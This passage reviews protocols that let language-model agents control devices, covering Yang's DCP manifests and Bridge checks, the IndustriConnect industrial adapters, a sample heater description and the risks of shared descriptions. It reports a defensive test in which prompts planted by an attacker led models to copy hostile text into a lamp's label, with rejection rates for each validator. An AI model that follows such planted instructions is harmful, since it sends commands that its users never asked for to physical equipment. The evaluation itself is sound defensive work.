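Many lamps, sensors and motors run on microcontrollers, single chips that may have only 32 to 64 KB of program memory. A minimal MCP server takes up roughly 80 to 120 KB. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) proposes a smaller system, DCP, whose on-device software takes up 27.6 KB.

A DCP device comes with a manifest, a text file that lists its commands. Yang calls the commands intents because each names a purpose, such as `set_brightness`, instead of an address in the chip's memory. The entry for `set_brightness` defines the level as a percentage between 0 and 100 and requires the caller to have the `lamp.write` permission.

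The agent communicates with the chip through the Bridge, a program on another computer that offers each intent to the model as an MCP tool. The Bridge checks that the intent and its arguments exist, that each value has the right type and is within its range, and that the session has the required permission. If a check fails, the Bridge returns an error, such as `capability_required`, and sends nothing to the device. If the call passes, the Bridge packs it into a message with a six-byte header. Setting the lamp to 50% takes 19 bytes, compared with about 180 for the equivalent MCP request. The device sends back a reply or an error.

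An intent can also support a dry run, in which the device returns a predicted result without changing anything. An agent could request a dry run before it unlocks a door. The prediction comes from the device's own software, so it might show that the door is already unlocked but not that the bolt is jammed.

Yang tested the checks with 60 prompts designed to produce bad calls for a smart lamp. Five language models made 675 calls in response, and Yang passed these to the Bridge and to the validators of other interfaces. The table shows the share each rejected.

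| Type of bad request | DCP | OpenAPI with limits and permissions | Plain MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting the lamp without permission | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Instructions planted in the prompt by an attacker | 78% | 78% | 1% |

OpenAPI is a common format for describing web interfaces. An MCP tool's schema can also contain value ranges and text limits, so the comparison with MCP is less favorable to DCP than it looks. The 100% was almost guaranteed, since no session had permission to restart the lamp. In most of the other attacks, the model copied the attacker's text into the lamp's label. Limits on the label's length and characters stopped 118 of these 153 calls. Yang had added those limits after an earlier run of the test showed they were needed, so the 78% may not hold for untested attacks.

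DCP rejected only 11% of the calls in the out-of-range category and 6% of those in the unit category. The models had usually corrected the value themselves, so the low rejection rates aren't necessarily a weakness. When asked to set the brightness to 200, for instance, the models mostly sent 100.

The checks add almost no time. On the same type of chip, a round trip took a median of 15.60 ms with DCP and 15.59 ms with a plain text format. These times cover the link to the device but not the model. If a model takes 3 seconds per turn, as in the pump example, the link accounts for about 0.5% of the turn. The unrounded difference between the two formats is at most 5 microseconds, so it would take at least 200,000 calls to add one second. There is therefore little reason to skip the checks to save time, even in a script that makes 60 calls per second. These measurements don't show whether an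 agent can respond fast enough to control a process.

### Tools for industrial protocols

Factories already have standard protocols for exchanging data with machines, but most language models can't use them directly. *IndustriConnect*, a set of adapters by Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), makes three of these protocols available as MCP tools. The last column of the table lists the faults the team deliberately introduced in its tests.

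| Protocol | How a program finds a value | Tools | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | By the number of a register, a small memory cell | 17 | Read an invalid register; write too large a number |
| MQTT/Sparkplug B | By subscribing to a named topic | 15 | Publish to an empty topic; subscribe with an invalid delivery setting |
| OPC UA | By browsing a tree of named objects | 7 | Read a nonexistent object; write the wrong type of value |

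Every adapter returns its results in the same four parts: whether the call succeeded, the data, any error, and details such as how long the call took. An agent can therefore recognize a blocked write the same way whichever protocol the machine uses.

Xavier and colleagues fixed the calls in advance, so no language model chose them, and ran them on simulated devices on the same computer. All 480 normal runs (16 tasks, repeated 30 times each) succeeded. This shows that the adapters work consistently, which a plant needs before it connects an agent, but it provides no evidence that an agent would pick the right tool.

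The fault tests covered the six faults in the table and a three-step sequence with one bad input, again with 30 runs each. In all 210 runs, the adapter returned a clear error instead of crashing or reporting success. This matters most for the oversized Modbus value, because a register holds only whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. Software that dropped the extra binary digits would store 70,000 as 4,464, and the machine would accept a setting that nobody had requested. The adapters also reconnected after each of 60 forced restarts of the simulated equipment.

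All of these faults break a protocol rule. As with accelerator channels, a valid value in the wrong register would be harder to detect. Modbus doesn't record that register 40 holds a valve position or that the number is a percentage. That information is in a separate register map, and Xavier and colleagues note that real plants often start with incomplete maps.

Engineers can also write a small interface by hand for one machine. Yanguas-Gil describes this approach for atomic layer deposition, a process that builds very thin films by exposing a surface to different gases in turn. LabVIEW, a common program for laboratory equipment, runs the reactor, and a layer of Python code in front of LabVIEW offers only a small set of operations.

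The same Python interface works with MCP, direct tool calls and conventional optimization programs, so the laboratory isn't tied to one kind of agent. For testing, engineers can replace the reactor behind the interface with a simulation, and the agent still gets the same operations. IndustriConnect's simulated devices serve the same purpose. However, an agent can't use any LabVIEW function that the interface leaves out.

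### A device entry for a heater

Suppose an agent has to control the water temperature in a tank. A poor description might consist of a function called `set_temp` that takes one number. A better one could look like this:

```yaml
device: tank 2 heater
quantity: water temperature at the outlet
unit: degrees Celsius
range: 15 to 75
write: tank2.heater.target
read: tank2.outlet.temperature
settling_time: 8 minutes for a 5-degree change
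side_effects: also warms tank 3, which shares a wall
safe_state: heater off, circulation pump on
```

The next table shows an error that each field can prevent, and how much ordinary software can do without relying on the model.

| Field | Error | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The agent takes the water temperature for that of the heating element | Show the name with every reading |
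| Unit | A user asks for 72, meaning Fahrenheit, and the agent sends 72 °C | Require a unit and convert it |
| Range | The agent sends 750 instead of 75 | Reject the call |
| Write endpoint | The agent changes the heater in tank 3 | Permit only this endpoint for the task |
| Read endpoint | The agent rereads the target and reports that the water has reached it | Return the measured temperature after each write |
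| Settling time | The agent sees no change after 10 seconds and raises the target again | Delay the check or the next change |
| Side effects | The agent notices that tank 3 is getting warmer and looks for a fault there | Add a reading from tank 3 |
| Safe state | After a fault, the agent also turns off the pump, and water boils around the heater | Apply the safe state automatically |

The fields work best together. If a model sets a target of 72 °C instead of 72 °F, a range check alone would miss the mistake because 72 °C is within the permitted range, and the water would end up 50 °C too hot. The safe state is also useful if the model stops replying, because the harness can switch the device to it after a set time.

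Yang's manifest for the lamp has fields for units, ranges and permissions, but none for settling time, side effects or a safe state. An MHS user can put this information in a tag. But a settling time in plain text helps only if the model reads it and waits, whereas a harness can enforce the wait if settling time has its own field. A good standard would therefore use separate fields for whatever software can check and free text for the rest.

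### OPC UA and the Thing Description

Machine-readable descriptions of devices existed long before language models. OPC UA, the third protocol in IndustriConnect, includes an information model that arranges a machine's data as typed objects with defined relationships. A temperature, for example, can have an engineering unit and a normal range. A program can find a tank's outlet temperature by browsing from the plant to the tank to the sensor, much as the accelerator agents searched a tree of channels. Industry groups have agreed on common models for many types of machine.

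The Thing Description, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, is a text file that lists a device's properties, actions and events. For a property such as water temperature, it can give the unit, the minimum and maximum, whether the value is read-only, and the address for reading it. The first six fields of the heater entry therefore fit existing formats. The Thing Description's basic vocabulary has no field for settling time or side effects, but users can add their own terms.

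Yang criticizes the Thing Description for lacking a fixed message format, a compact version for small chips and safety features designed for language models. The lack of a fixed message format is largely intentional, because the Thing Description describes devices that already use various protocols. Yang plans to let DCP import Thing Descriptions, so manufacturers that have written them wouldn't have to start again.

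Laboratory instruments have had their own standard, SiLA 2, since 2018. In noze's view, the new element in MHS is a description written for a model to read, including physical constraints and safety limits. The difference is modest, since a Thing Description can also include plain-language explanations. No published experiment appears to compare MHS, OPC UA and a Thing Description using the same agent and machine.

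Someone who knows the plant has to fill in the description, whatever its format, as with the accelerator ontology. A converter can copy a unit from an OPC UA model into an MHS driver, but it can't supply a unit that nobody entered. MHS may make this easier by having an agent interview the staff, but only if they remember to mention details such as the shared wall.

### When a shared description is wrong

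A standard also makes mistakes easier to spread. Suppose 200 laboratories own the same model of heater. If each writes its own description and 10% make a serious error, 20 laboratories have a bad description. If the manufacturer writes a single description with a 2% chance of a serious error, the expected number of laboratories with a bad description falls to four, but there is a 2% chance that all 200 have one. The error would also be harder to notice, because laboratories that compared descriptions would find that they agree.

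These numbers are invented, but the manufacturer probably has a better chance than a busy graduate student of getting the unit and range right. It can also correct an error for every laboratory that installs the update. But a partial update can go unnoticed, because DCP identifies an intent by a code calculated from its name alone. If new software on the lamp changed the brightness scale from 0–100 to 0–255 but kept the name, an old manifest would still appear to match, and a request for 50% would set the lamp to about 20%. A code calculated from the whole entry would reveal the mismatch.

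Incomplete descriptions may be the more common problem. The manufacturer can't know that tank 2 shares a wall with tank 3, or that the lining of a particular tank softens at 60 °C, so laboratories need to add these details to the description. A sensible rule would let them narrow a safety range but not widen it. Some facts will be missing from both the manufacturer's description and the laboratory's additions, as the bubbles at Genentech showed.

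Enforced limits give less protection if they come from the same file as the description. If someone types 750 instead of 75 as the heater's maximum, the agent gets the wrong range and the driver allows it. A separate thermal switch that cuts the power at 80 °C would still work. Industrial standards also keep safety functions apart. The OPC Foundation, which maintains OPC UA, specifies a separate communication layer intended only for safety devices.

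Regulators may treat some descriptions as safety components. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, and covers safety functions based on AI. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* argues that an MHS file that limits a robot arm's speed and angles performs a safety function. Manufacturers of high-risk machinery would then need more than their own declaration of compliance. This is a news outlet's interpretation, not a ruling, and it seems strongest where nothing else limits the arm.

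Conformance tests catch only some of these mistakes. DCP has a public suite of sample messages that lets programmers working in different languages check that their software produces the same bytes, but a heater with the wrong unit in its manifest would still pass. A laboratory can test most of the heater entry in one supervised run of about ten minutes by raising the target 5 degrees and measuring the water with a separate thermometer. This would show whether the endpoints belong to the right tank, whether the unit is correct and how long the water temperature takes to settle. A second thermometer in tank 3 would reveal the side effect, but the tester would have to think of putting one there.
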